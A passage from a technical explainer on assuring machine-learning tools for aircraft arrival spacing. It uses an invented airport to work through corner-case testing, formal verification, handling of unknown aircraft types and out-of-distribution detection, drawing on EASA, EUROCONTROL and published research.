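Many of the 256 corners describe weather that cannot exist, such as a headwind that alternates between 0 and 40 knots from one height to the next. With two limits at each of five heights, there are 32 wind profiles. If the experts accept only a uniform wind, either 0 or 40 knots at every height, two profiles and 16 corners remain. But a strong wind above calm air at the surface does occur, especially on clear nights. If the experts also allow one change from calm to strong on the way up, there are six profiles and 48 corners, three times as many to test.

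A sudden step from 0 to 40 knots is still extreme. The experts might cap the difference between neighbouring heights at 15 knots, which removes the four profiles with a step but creates new corners. For example, the strongest profile above a calm surface is now 0, 15, 30, 40 and 40 knots. The developers need to test this profile as well, because if they delete the impossible corners without adding the new ones, the plan will omit the most extreme weather that can really happen.

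EASA includes identifying infeasible corner cases in the work of defining the ODD, so the developer first decides which cases to exclude. To judge which of COAST's artificial inputs are feasible, De Petris and colleagues combine operational experience with statistics from local data. Each exclusion makes the test easier to pass, so it would be sensible for someone who did not train the models to approve it.

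A single recorded flight in the deleted region shows that the deletion rule is wrong, but finding no flights there hardly ever proves the rule right. If none of 60,000 independent arrivals falls in the region, the 95% upper bound on its share of traffic is 0.005%. With 200,000 arrivals a year, that bound still allows ten flights in the region.

### Covering the combinations with fewer tests

A covering design is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two features, or any three. If all 256 corners were possible, six well-chosen ones would include every pair of limits, and twelve would include every triple. The six-test design may miss a fault that occurs only when three features are at particular limits, because any three features have eight combinations of limits and six tests can include at most six of them.

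The developers can also make a test design respect the feasibility rules by treating the wind profile as a single feature with six values. Combined with crosswind, temperature and pressure, this feature gives the 48 corners, and 12 tests cover all pairs of feature values. Adding the 40 follower types raises the number of corners to 1,920, of which 240 are enough to cover all pairs.

A linear model and some boosted trees can handle 1,920 cases in moments, so the developers can run every corner and search the results automatically for impossible distances or sudden jumps. Expert time is more limited, so they can use the covering design to choose the 240 cases that people examine one by one.

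The same combinations show what is missing from the recorded data. MLEAP's researchers found more than 80 methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative, and selected about 20 for testing (EASA, 2024, conference slides). One of these, a graph-based search, lists "maximum uncovered patterns", the broadest combinations with too few records. The invented airport has 240 pairs with at least 30 knots of headwind and 300 below −5 °C. If only 12 pairs have both and the developers require at least 30, the search lists "strong headwind and cold" once, without listing every aircraft type within it. The method works best with a few features that have distinct categories. Its results also depend on the threshold, and with a minimum of ten pairs it would not list this gap.

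None of the methods tested measured completeness directly. Galibert and colleagues call the information from these methods "fuzzy" and conclude that experts still have to interpret it. In MLEAP's work on aircraft damage, extra images made by altering existing ones packed the data more densely but covered a smaller area in a plot of its main features. The researchers took this to mean that the data was more complete but less representative. The pattern of activity inside the model did not change, so they concluded that the model had learned nothing from the extra images.

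Developers can fill empty corners of the table with artificial flights and train on them, but the model may predict real flights in the same weather no better than before. Border samples used for training also can't serve as an independent test.

### What to compare the prediction with

A constructed sample has no measured outcome because it does not come from a real flight. The developers can calculate how far the prediction moved but not whether it was right, so the pass rate over these samples is not an estimate of the 2% error rate.

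Physics provides some of the missing answers. For example, when only the temperature changes, the direction and approximate size of the effect are predictable. Pilots fly the approach by indicated airspeed, and in warm, thin air the same indicated speed means a higher true speed. Warming from 15 to 35 °C raises true speed by about 3.4%, or 5 knots for an aircraft at 147.5 knots. Over 122 seconds this adds 0.17 nautical miles to the required distance. If the models predict a shorter distance at the hot edge, something is wrong, even though no one knows the exact answer.

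COAST's generic test uses a second model for comparison. As De Petris and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. The developers construct artificial inputs for different aircraft types, runways and winds, including very rare events.
2. They run each input through the whole machine-learning chain and record the FTD, the ITD and the compression.
3. They calculate the same quantities with a simple analytical model, whose only inputs are aircraft type and wind and whose parameters come from a separate data set.
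4. They explain the differences, taking into account how likely each input is in operation.

The two results should differ. In common conditions, the machine-learning chain should need smaller buffers because it uses more information. It should leave more room in rare conditions, where the selector uses the conservative strategy. A buffer that shrinks as conditions become rarer is therefore a warning sign. De Petris and colleagues publish no distances from this comparison, so readers cannot tell how closely COAST follows this pattern.

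The pattern can fail if the coverage checks omit a feature that matters. EASA's list of the features in COAST's coverage checks for the FTD does not include temperature. If the invented airport copied that list, an A320 in a moderate wind at −10 °C would count as covered, and the cold would not trigger a larger buffer, however rare it was. The analytical model also ignores temperature, so it would not reveal the problem, and an expert would have to notice it.

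### A line and a tree beyond the last training value

Beyond the strongest wind in its training data, a linear model continues along its slope, whereas a tree has no further splits and gives the same output for every stronger wind. COAST uses a linear model for flying time and trees for the buffer, so past that point the predicted flying time keeps changing while the buffer stays fixed.

An A320 at the invented airport flies the last 5 nautical miles at an airspeed of 147.5 knots, which takes 122.0 seconds in calm air and 141.2 seconds in a 20-knot headwind. Most flights land in light or moderate wind, so we assume the linear model passes through these two points, with a slope of 0.96 seconds per knot. The strongest headwind in the A320's training data is 32 knots.

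The true flying time in stronger wind depends on the airspeed crews choose. If they keep the same airspeed, the time rises faster than the line. But crews often fly faster in a strong headwind to protect against gusts. In this example, they add half of any headwind above 20 knots to their airspeed.

The buffer model's last split is at a headwind of 28 knots. The flights above it cluster around 30 knots, where followers need an average of 0.13 miles more than predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.05 miles. The model uses the 0.98 quantile, 0.23 miles, as the buffer for every headwind above 28 knots.

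| Headwind (knots) | Predicted time (s) | Time at constant airspeed (s) | Time if crews add speed (s) | Average shortfall if crews add speed (nautical miles) | Error rate with the 0.23-mile buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150.8 | 153.2 | 146.9 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 35 | 155.5 | 160.0 | 150.0 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 40 | 160.3 | 167.4 | 153.2 | 0.23 | 50% |

The tool exactly meets its target in 30-knot winds, but at 40 knots half the aircraft arrive too early. The coverage check may not catch this. If the top wind band runs from 30 to 40 knots and almost all its flights had winds between 30 and 32, the band still passes, and the selector uses the models at 40 knots too.

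An edge test at 40 knots would show the developers that the buffer has stopped responding to the wind. But they could miss the danger if they compare the machine-learning model with an analytical model that assumes one average airspeed for each aircraft type. The analytical model would predict 167.4 seconds and the machine-learning model 160.3. Both predictions are too long, because neither model allows for what the crews do in strong wind. The machine-learning model would still look more cautious, because an earlier predicted arrival leads to a wider gap.

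Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they would be wrong in different ways. Suppose the prediction for a given corner case has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, two correct models agree within 0.1 miles 90% of the time, and two models with unrelated errors agree only 5% of the time. Agreement then lowers the chance of a bad error from 10% to 0.6%. If half of the possible errors come from assumptions that both models share, agreement lowers it only to 5.5%.

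Calibrating the analytical model on separate flights prevents the two models from sharing errors caused by the peculiarities of a single sample. They can still share errors if both use the same wind forecast or the same assumptions about how pilots fly. A regulator could use a written list of such common assumptions to see which errors the generic test cannot find. A few flights in a training simulator, or recordings from a windier airport, could then be used to check the most doubtful assumptions.

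### Sensor noise at the limit

De Petris and colleagues check stability specifically at edge and corner cases. In the definition of model stability, the input limit δ should come from the accuracy of the sensors, and the output limit ε from the change in spacing that controllers can tolerate.

If the wind sensors or the forecast have a common bias, the headwind is wrong in the same direction at all five heights, so changing the value at one height at a time would understate the effect. In a linear model with positive weights for all five, moving them all in the same direction produces the largest possible shift in the prediction.

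Small jumps in boosted trees can add up to a larger one, even when no single tree looks suspicious. When the airport records wind in whole knots, many trees may split at the same value, such as 31.5 knots. If thirty trees each add 0.01 miles above that split, the marker moves by 0.3 miles when the reading changes from 31 to 32 knots.

At the border, noise can also change which strategy the tool uses. Suppose the error in the wind reading has a standard deviation of 2 knots. When the true headwind is 41 knots, outside the ODD, the reading is 40 or less about 31% of the time, and the selector may use the models in conditions they were not designed for. The developers should therefore test the models past the limit, for instance up to 44 knots, as well as just inside it.

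The reverse error sends a flight at 39 knots to the conservative strategy. If that strategy adds 0.3 miles, the chevron jumps back and forth whenever the reading crosses 40 knots. Engineers commonly fix this kind of problem with two thresholds. The tool would switch to the conservative strategy above 40 knots and return to the models only below 37.

### Proving a property for a whole region

A stability test with a hundred disturbed inputs can miss a jump that lies between them. Formal verification covers every input in a region by mathematical reasoning. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, explains the idea for neural networks that replace slower calculations. The developer draws a box of permitted inputs z around a point x, for instance by letting each value vary by 5%, and sets a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for the output. For a model with one output, the software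 then looks for the largest value in the box of

g(z) = max( f(z) − u(x), l(x) − f(z) )

If this maximum is zero or less, no input in the box takes the output outside its limits, and the property is proved. If it is positive, the input that produces it is a counterexample. However, a percentage is a poor way to size the box at a border. A 5% margin would not change the wind at all for the 9% of arrivals with no headwind, because 5% of zero is zero. A fixed margin in knots avoids this.

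COAST's types of model are well suited to such proofs. For a linear model, the largest change in the prediction is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each multiplied by the permitted error. If the five headwind weights are positive and add up to 0.96 seconds per knot, errors of up to 2 knots change the predicted flying time by at most 1.92 seconds, anywhere in the domain. Boosted trees divide the box into a finite number of pieces, each with a constant output, so a solver can search for the highest and lowest outputs. The search can become very slow with many trees, but a box only 4 knots wide crosses few of the splits.

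Neural networks are harder. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a 2023 study with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learning assurance. The test case was a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than a wrong distance between two aircraft.

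In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) expressed requirements for the network, such as stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties. A monotonic estimate moves in only one direction as a given input pattern grows. Proving these properties for all possible inputs was too demanding, so they replaced each global property with a set of local ones, defined around the points of the test data. One step of the analysis used abstract interpretation, which calculates an outer limit for the network's possible outputs, and the other used simulation to search for counterexamples.

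The project showed that the approach works on an industrial network, and Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the problem in *Benchmark* for others to test their tools on. EASA concluded that the tools still need to scale better. The local proofs also do not cover the space between test points, and Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to calculate how much they can miss as a result. For a spacing tool, proofs around recorded flights would give little assurance about an empty corner, so the developers would have to centre some of the boxes on constructed border samples.

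A formal search can find faults that people did not expect. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how a Collins team used the verification tool Marabou to analyse a Boeing neural network for avoiding collisions. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Edge tests are meant to find this kind of failure, although the developers first had to think of the rule that the aircraft should turn away.

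The equivalent rule for COAST might be that more headwind never shortens the predicted flying time. In a linear model, the developers can check this by looking at the signs of the weights. A model could follow this rule and still make the error in the A320 example, where the predicted time rises with the headwind, as it should, but by too much.

### A runway tool in random and realistic wind

In a NASA study, *Formal verification of a machine learning tool for runway configuration assistance*, Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam (2025) tested a different air traffic tool over its whole range of winds. The tool recommends which runways an airport should use and in which direction. It had learned from historical data by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that led to good results. The safety criteria were wind limits, which on a dry runway were 25 knots of crosswind and 10 knots of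 tailwind.

For the worst-case test, the researchers drew 100,000 random winds for each of three airports. All directions were equally likely, as were all speeds up to 30 knots at Charlotte and 40 knots at Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth. For the realistic test, they used weather from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how wind changes from hour to hour. They chose 100 days, simulated each one 100 times and checked the recommendations against the same limits.

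In the headline result, 70% of the recommendations met the criteria in worst-case wind and 94% in realistic wind. The 70% matches Denver's 70.5%, the lowest of the three airports. Dallas-Fort Worth reached 84.5% and Charlotte 100%, so the unweighted average is 85%.

| Airport | Crosswind violations, random wind | Crosswind violations, realistic wind | Tailwind violations, random wind | Tailwind violations, realistic wind |
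|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denver | 16.7% | 3.7% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 6.2% | 1.3% | 20.3% | 2.6% |

Charlotte's 4.7% violation rate seems to contradict its overall score of 100%. Both configurations there use parallel north–south runways, so switching between them doesn't reduce the crosswind. About 4.3% of winds drawn as in the study exceed the 25-knot crosswind limit whichever configuration the tool recommends. Most of these violations were therefore unavoidable, and the researchers may have left them out of the overall score. Denver has east–west runways as well as north–south ones, and only about 1% of the random winds would leave it without a safe choice, so nearly all of its failures look avoidable.

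The published formula for the tailwind adds the angles of the wind and the runway, when it should subtract one from the other. The result is the same for north–south runways, but for an east–west runway the formula turns a tailwind into a headwind and a headwind into a tailwind. This may be only a printing error, but if the software used the formula as printed, some of Denver's failures could be mistakes in the check.

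Razzaghi and colleagues used model checking, a formal method that explores a system's possible states. They applied it to sampled winds and simulated days, so their results are frequencies, not proofs for every wind. These frequencies depend on how the winds were sampled. Speeds were spread evenly from 0 to 40 knots, so three eighths of the winds were above 25 knots, a far larger share than at a normal airport.

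### Failures far from any border

Cofer distinguishes inputs near the boundary of the ODD, inputs that differ slightly from training points, and inputs between training points. Border tests are least informative about the last group. Suppose the invented airport has only 11 training flights with headwinds of 17 to 19 knots and temperatures above 28 °C, all by unusually consistent crews. The trees may give these conditions a buffer of 0.05 miles, which is far too small. Neither the headwind nor the temperature is at a limit, so the model could still pass all 16 edge cases and all 48 feasible corner cases.

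A linear model's highest and lowest outputs over a box of inputs always occur at corners, so if every corner gives a plausible flying time, every point inside does too. This is not true of boosted trees, whose smallest buffer can occur anywhere in the box. Even the linear model's largest error can be inside the box, because real flying times do not vary linearly with the inputs.

Proofs around the corners cover very little of the interior. If each proof extends inwards by 5% of every feature's range, all 256 together cover 0.1⁸, or one hundred-millionth, of the eight-dimensional box. Some failures, like the earlier one involving a single airline's crews on one aircraft type, depend on categories that can't be placed on a numerical scale.

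Developers can search the interior with a dense grid. Ten values for each of the eight features and 40 aircraft types make four billion inputs. A computer that makes a million predictions per second would finish in just over an hour. The search would find jumps and implausibly small buffers, including the pocket at 18 knots. Cofer recommends such high-resolution coverage for systems with few, simple inputs. A grid search cannot measure prediction errors, because almost none of the four billion inputs match a real flight.

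To limit the model's error between recorded flights, developers must assume how fast the required distance can change. Suppose that the required distance and the model's output each change by at most 0.034 miles per knot of headwind. The model's error can then grow by at most 0.07 miles when the headwind differs by one knot from that of a recorded flight. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière) presents a formal method for bounding errors on new inputs, in place of the usual statistical bounds with a confidence level.

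Such reasoning works well with one feature because 12,000 flights leave hardly any gaps between 0 and 40 knots. Spread evenly over eight features, the same flights cover only about three values of each. The nearest recorded flight is then often so different that the bound is too wide to be useful.

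## Testing values and conditions the model has never seen

In the last example, the region around 18 knots held 11 training flights, but some arrivals have no counterpart in the training data. Software can detect a new aircraft type, airline or runway by checking a list of those in the training data. Detecting a number beyond the largest training value, or in an empty region between recorded values, takes a statistical judgement. An arrival may also look ordinary in every recorded respect while an unrecorded condition, such as ice on the wings, changes its speed.

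De Petris and colleagues do not publish their procedure for unseen values, so a developer has to design a test for each of these situations.

### What the model does with an unknown aircraft type

Before a model can use an aircraft type, software has to turn its name into numbers, a step called encoding. De Petris and colleagues say only that this is easy, which is true for known types, but the common encodings differ greatly in how they handle an unknown type.

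One-hot encoding gives each aircraft type its own yes-or-no entry. At the invented airport, a type outside the list of 40 gets a no in all 40 entries, unless the program stops with an error, which would be safer. The prediction then includes no weight for the type, so in an ElasticNet it is roughly an average over the known types. Developers often drop one of the 40 entries because the other 39 determine it. If they dropped the A320 entry, the model treats every unknown type as an A320.

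Numbering the types from 1 to 40 takes less space, but the order is arbitrary. If the new type becomes number 41, it falls on the same side of every split as number 40, so a decision tree treats the two as the same type.

Target encoding replaces a type with its average outcome in the training data. For a type with n flights, developers usually pull this average towards the overall one:

(n × average for the type + m × overall average) / (n + m)

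The constant m sets the strength of the pull. An unknown type has n = 0 and simply gets the overall average.

Neural networks often represent each category with an embedding, a short list of numbers learned during training. An embedding reserved for unknown categories keeps its random starting values unless the developers relabel some training flights as "unknown".

The developers can describe the aircraft by its landing weight, wingspan and published landing speed instead of encoding its name. A new type then has meaningful inputs from the first day, although their values may lie outside the training range.

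Suppose a new jet has a ground speed of 146 knots in the wind of the earlier example and must land 122 seconds behind its leader. It needs a gap of 4.95 nautical miles. The speeds below are invented.

| Encoding | Speed the model assumes (knots) | Predicted distance (nautical miles) | Shortfall (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, all 40 entries | 131 (average over types) | 4.44 | 0.51 |
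| One-hot, A320 dropped | 135.7 (A320) | 4.60 | 0.35 |
| Numbered list | 118 (type 40, a turboprop) | 4.00 | 0.95 |
| Target encoding | 136 (average over flights) | 4.61 | 0.34 |
| Physical features | 144 | 4.88 | 0.07 |

A 0.2-mile buffer covers only the last shortfall. All five distances look normal on a radar screen, so neither a controller nor an output check would detect the mistake.

### Does the tool switch over?

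COAST should never display these distances. A new type has no flights in the coverage set, so the selector should choose the conservative strategy. The simplest test is to send a flight plan with a made-up type code through the complete tool and confirm that the selector chooses that strategy. The selector is ordinary software, so the developers can test every runway and wind band in a few minutes.

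The test has to start from the raw flight plan because an earlier step may replace the unknown code. EASA describes a EUROCONTROL prediction library with settings for replacing invalid inputs with acceptable values. If a spacing tool did this before the selector checked its list, the new jet would reach the selector as a familiar type and pass. A new variant with different wings or engines also passes as a familiar type, without any software fault, when it flies under the old type's code.

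The developers should also try the made-up type as the leader. COAST's conservative buffers depend partly on the leader's type, so an unknown leader has no buffer. De Petris and colleagues write that the conservative models can handle unseen cases, but for missing types they describe only the flying time. One safe choice would be to use the largest buffer for any leader in the same category.

For an unknown airline flying a common aircraft type, the conservative flying time is based on that type's average airspeed across all known airlines. If the new airline's crews fly unusually fast, only the conservative buffer protects the pair. A new runway with a steeper approach could have the same effect.

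A new aircraft type needs a wake minimum as well as a predicted speed. SESAR's *Controller Tools Optimise Pairwise Arrivals Based on Time and Distance* describes a scheme with separate minima for every pairing of the 96 most common types in Europe, and 20 broader categories for the rest. EASA lists a further safeguard for TBS-ORD. If the follower's type has no time-based minimum, the tool must use the distance-based one, which doesn't require a speed forecast.

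### Withholding a known type

A made-up code tests the switch but not whether the conservative distance is long enough, because no made-up aircraft has ever landed. For that, the developers can pretend that a known type is new:

1. Remove every pair with this type, as leader or follower, from the data used for training, tuning and coverage.
2. Retrain the whole chain, including the conservative strategy.
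3. Run all recorded pairs with this type as the follower through the retrained tool. These flights had no influence on it, so the test can use all of them and not only those in the test set.
4. Confirm that the selector switches every time, and count the errors.
5. Turn the selector off and repeat the run, to see how much harm the switch prevents.

For a new aircraft type, COAST uses the "worst-case behaviour" of the wake category. De Petris and colleagues do not define this term, so suppose it means the average speed of the fastest type in the category. The invented airport has 19 types in its medium category. In the example wind, the fastest flies at 140 knots and the next fastest at 135. The conservative buffer is 0.3 miles.

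When the developers withhold any of the 18 slower types, the 140-knot type remains in the data and the spacing is generous. When they withhold the 140-knot type, the worst case drops to 135 knots. The first estimate is then 4.58 miles, and the buffer raises it to 4.88. The withheld type needs 4.74 miles on average. If individual flights vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, about 10% need more than 4.88 miles, which is five times the target error rate. With 600 recorded pairs of this type, the developers would find nearly 60 errors.

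Eighteen tests pass and one fails badly, and the failure is the most informative result. If a new type is equally likely to take any place in the speed ranking of 20, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being faster than all 19 known types. More flights of the known types would not change that chance. Even if the airport withheld each of its 40 types in turn and every test passed, the 95% upper bound on the share of new types that fail would be 7.2%, assuming the 40 are independent samples of the types that might arrive.

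For the new 146-knot jet, the conservative strategy uses 140 knots, which with the buffer gives 5.04 miles. The tool cuts this to the old minimum of 5.0 miles. About 30% of the jet's flights would need more than 5.0 miles to keep 122 seconds, but they would be no closer than under the old distance rule.

### Why a withheld type may be too easy

Withholding the whole A320 family is a harder test than withholding only the A320, which leaves the closely related A319 and A321 in the airport's data. Those two types keep the category's worst case realistic and, if the model uses physical features, provide examples of how a similar aircraft flies.

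The developers have also seen data from the withheld aircraft type. They chose the inputs, the wind bands and the size of the conservative buffer using records that included its flights, and retraining the model without those flights does not undo those choices. Crews have years of practice on the withheld type, whereas the first crews on a new type may fly more cautiously or follow procedures that their airline later changes.

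The test can be too hard when it withholds the airport's most common aircraft type. This removes a large part of the data, so the models for everything else get worse too. A real new type would add flights without removing existing data.

Developers can better imitate the arrival of a new aircraft type by using one that was once new to the airport. If the airport's records go back far enough, they can train the model only on flights from before that type first arrived, settle all their choices, and then test it on the type's first few months of flights. Few airports will have more than a handful of such introductions.

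### Numbers outside the data and gaps within it

A range check with an upper limit of 40 knots catches a headwind of 44 knots, as long as the tool does not first reduce the reading to 40. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn about a similar step with camera images. Brightening a dark image puts its brightness within the permitted range, but the image still contains less information than one taken in daylight.

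Range checks ignore combinations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, taking correlation into account. For two features that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, its square is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose headwinds at the invented airport average 12 knots with a standard deviation of 7, temperatures average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 8, and strong winds tend to be cold, with a correlation of ρ = −0.5. A flight with a headwind of 26 knots at −1 °C has a squared Mahalanobis distance, d², of 5.3. The same wind at 31 °C gives 16, although in both cases the wind and temperature are each two standard deviations from average. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one flight in 14 has a d² at least as large as the cold flight's, and about one in 3,000 has a d² at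 least as large as the hot flight's. With a limit of 9.2, which 1% of ordinary flights exceed, the check accepts the cold flight and rejects the hot one.

This measure assumes that the data form one oval cloud. The sparse region from the earlier example, at 18 knots and 29 °C, has a d² of only 7.1, so it passes. A density measure would find it, such as the distance from each new arrival to its 50th-nearest training flight. That distance is large in this region because it contains only 11 training flights.

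Distance and density both become less sensitive as the number of features grows. A reading three standard deviations from average gives d² = 9 on its own, well above the 1% limit of 6.6 for a single feature. Among eight independent features, the other seven add 7 on average, bringing the total to 16, but the limit rises to 20.1, so the odd reading usually goes unnoticed. It helps to run separate checks on small groups of features that matter physically.

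This kind of testing is called out-of-distribution detection. Cima and colleagues stress that its methods are statistical tests and cannot give a definite yes or no. Each method has a false-alarm rate and a missed-case rate. They also show that if a simplified version of the data clearly differs from the training data, the original data must differ too, but if the simplified version matches, the originals may still differ.

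Suppose an airport has 200,000 arrivals a year, 200 of them in unfamiliar conditions. A detector that catches 90% of these, with a 1% false alarm rate, would raise 180 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, and miss 20 arrivals. The false alarms are acceptable. If each adds 0.3 miles, or eight seconds, the total loss is about four and a half hours of runway time a year. The 20 missed arrivals matter more, and the 90% detection rate is the hardest number to establish because it depends on which unfamiliar conditions the developers thought to test.

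*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2023) compared novelty detectors on tables of hospital records. Detecting cases very different from the training data was nearly a solved problem, but detecting moderately different ones was not. For a spacing tool, a temperature in the wrong units would resemble the easy cases, and a slightly faster variant of a known aircraft would resemble the hard ones.

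### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether better algorithms could remove these limits. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on normal examples, but in use an unknown share of its inputs comes from another, unknown source. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grows, whatever that source is.

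It is provably impossible in general to learn, from normal data alone, the best rule for rejecting foreign inputs when normal and foreign inputs can overlap. For example, suppose 10% of normal flights and 90% of foreign flights fall within a certain range of readings. If 1% of all flights are foreign, normal flights in that range make up 9.9% of all traffic and foreign flights in it make up 0.9%, so the best rule accepts the range. If half of all flights are foreign, the figures are 5% and 45%, and the best rule rejects it. The training data contain only normal flights, so they look the same in both cases, and no algorithm can choose the right rule both times.

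Fang and colleagues found that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, when inputs take infinitely many values and the detectors come from a family of limited flexibility. They also proved that detection is learnable under some restrictions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a family of detectors flexible enough to draw any boundary.

An aircraft type code fits the favourable case well, because an unknown code never equals a known one. Wind and temperature are less favourable. An unrecorded condition is the worst case, because abnormal flights can have exactly the same recorded inputs as normal ones.

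### A support model for familiar winds

The design of EUROCONTROL's dynamic wake-separation tool includes a detector of this kind. Frigerio and colleagues note that standard wake separations are safe in all conditions but larger than necessary in some weather. According to SESAR's *Real-Time Data Unlocks Dynamic Spacing Between Arrivals*, the tool would reduce these separations using aircraft data, weather data and live wake measurements from a lidar, which tracks air movement with laser light.

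De Petris and colleagues describe two models. The transport model predicts how long both of the leader's wakes take to drift a set distance from the runway centreline. The decay model predicts how long they take to weaken below a set strength. A wake that has moved away or died out is no longer a danger, so the tool uses the shorter of the two times. One badly wrong model is therefore enough to make the result unsafe. If each model predicts too short a time in 1% of cases, the combined rate can be as high as 2%.

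If the support model finds too few similar winds in the training data, the tool keeps the distance-based minimum. This is a stronger fallback than COAST's because it relies on an established rule rather than another estimate of speed. De Petris and colleagues don't say what counts as similar or how many flights are enough. They had tested the tool only on independent data from the same airport, which would contain few unfamiliar winds.

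Wakes depend on turbulence as well as wind, and they last longer in smooth, stable air than in turbulent air. If the support model compares only the wind, as the published description suggests, it could approve a reduction on a night with unusually little turbulence because similar winds have often occurred at the airport on more turbulent days. The live lidar would be valuable here because it measures the wakes directly.

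### Conditions that nobody recorded

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate EASA's sense of novelty with their take-off model, whose ODD contains only altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. The speed of sound depends on air temperature, which the developers left out of the ODD. On a day much warmer than those in the training data, the model can receive a normal altitude and Mach number and still give a response meant for a different airspeed.

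Ice is the unrecorded condition at the invented airport. Suppose the crew of an iced turboprop flies 10 knots faster than usual, which adds 0.34 miles to the distance needed for 122 seconds. With a buffer of 0.2 miles and a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, about 92% of these approaches are errors. If 1% of the type's flights have ice and the others have an error rate of 2%, the type's overall error rate is 2.9%. But 156 test pairs would include only one or two iced aircraft, so ice would barely affect the local test's result.

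No check on the recorded inputs can reliably separate these flights from the rest. If type, wind and temperature have the same distribution with ice as without it, then

P(alarm | ice) = P(alarm | no ice)

A detector with 1% false alarms therefore finds 1% of the iced aircraft, which is no better than picking flights at random.

In practice, ice forms in the cold, so temperature can help identify iced flights. If 30% of the type's flights arrive below 5 °C, including all the iced ones, an alarm for every arrival below 5 °C would catch every iced flight, but 29 out of 30 alarms would be false. An airport might accept that for one turboprop type, but someone has to think of ice before setting the alarm.

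One way to find conditions the model has never seen is to study the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. Developers usually look at their size, but their order in time is also useful. Cima and colleagues point out that an isolated glitch in a model has little bearing on the next prediction, whereas a model working in a poorly covered region is likely to make several large errors in a row. For 12,000 independent residuals, the correlation between one arrival and the next should be within about 0.02 of zero. A correlation of 0.05 would mean that neighbouring arrivals are affected by something the model does not account for. This may be only an error in the wind forecast, so the developers have to compare the residuals with other records, such as icing reports, maintenance logs and changes in airline procedures.

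Once they try the right record, they need very few flights to detect the shift. The average shift of four iced flights has a standard error of 0.05 miles, so a shift of 0.34 miles is almost seven standard errors. Even after a search through 200 possible explanations, about 3.5 standard errors would be convincing with the Bonferroni correction. But residuals can only reveal conditions that occurred while the airport was recording, and they become available after the landing, too late for the first aircraft affected.

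Expert review can find conditions that have not yet occurred. EASA expects specialists in the machine-learning component and the surrounding system to review whether the list of ODD parameters is complete. The list should include conditions defined in words, such as the season or the structure of the airspace. Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into environmental, operational and system-health groups, which make a useful checklist. The invented airport's ODD covers wind, temperature and aircraft type but has no system-health parameters. The tool would therefore have no input showing that an aircraft's flaps are stuck, which forces it to land much faster than normal. The remedy is a procedure, since the crew will normally report the problem and the controller can leave more room.

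Experts also overlook conditions, some of which are discovered only in use. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included a helicopter whose rotor rests on a part shaped somewhat like a cone. Experts reviewing the system would probably not have listed traffic cones in advance.

Rare conditions take a long time to appear. A condition that affects 1 in 200,000 arrivals has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in the airport's 60,000 records, and a 63% chance in a year with 200,000 arrivals. When a new condition is discovered, Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to redefine the ODD, usually by adding a parameter or setting a new limit.

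### EUROCONTROL's climb-and-descent predictor

The real safety case for another EUROCONTROL model illustrates these problems. The organisation's Network Manager, which balances air traffic with capacity across Europe, forecasts each flight's position and time. EASA reports an estimate of roughly 300 million such calculations on a normal day with 30,000 flights. The older method takes climb and descent rates from BADA, a table of aircraft performance. The new one uses a neural network with six hidden layers, trained on flights from January 2018 to September 2020.

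The developers first tried an embedding of the departure and destination airport names, but latitude and longitude worked much better. Coordinates also give the model a meaningful input for airports missing from its training data. However, they do not describe the surrounding mountains or local procedures, so aircraft may climb very differently from two airports that are close together.

Aircraft type, airline and individual registration each enter the network as a single number. To measure each input's importance, the developers shuffled its values among flights and checked how much worse the predictions became. In an early version of the network, shuffling the aircraft type worsened climb predictions about ten times as much as descent predictions, so an unknown type is probably a greater problem in the climb. Unknown registrations must be far more common than unknown types, because every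 newly delivered aircraft has a new registration.

The main test could not show how the model handles values it has never seen. The developers set aside a random 5% of about 370 million samples, so nearly every airport, aircraft type and registration in the test set would also have been in the training data. They then replayed whole days of traffic from 2020. The new method improved the average network measure by 5.5% for 14 February, 6.1% for 10 August and 4.6% for 18 December. The first two days fall within the training period. The gain was smallest for 18 December, the only day after that period, as would be expected if the model had partly memorised its training flights, but a single day is weak evidence.

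EASA's 2024 concept paper says the model's robustness "remains to be investigated", for example with an unknown airport or aircraft type. The case study follows the numbering of the 2021 edition, so this statement may be several years older than the paper. If the network proved unreliable, the older calculation would take over.

*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) sets out the safety requirements for that arrangement. The trajectory software must be able to calculate the rates another way, for example from BADA, and must check each prediction against set criteria. The fallback only helps if these checks catch a bad prediction. If the network gives a new jet the climb rate of an average one, the number is wrong but plausible, so it passes the checks. Checking the aircraft against a list of known types would be more reliable, but the requirements do not include this.

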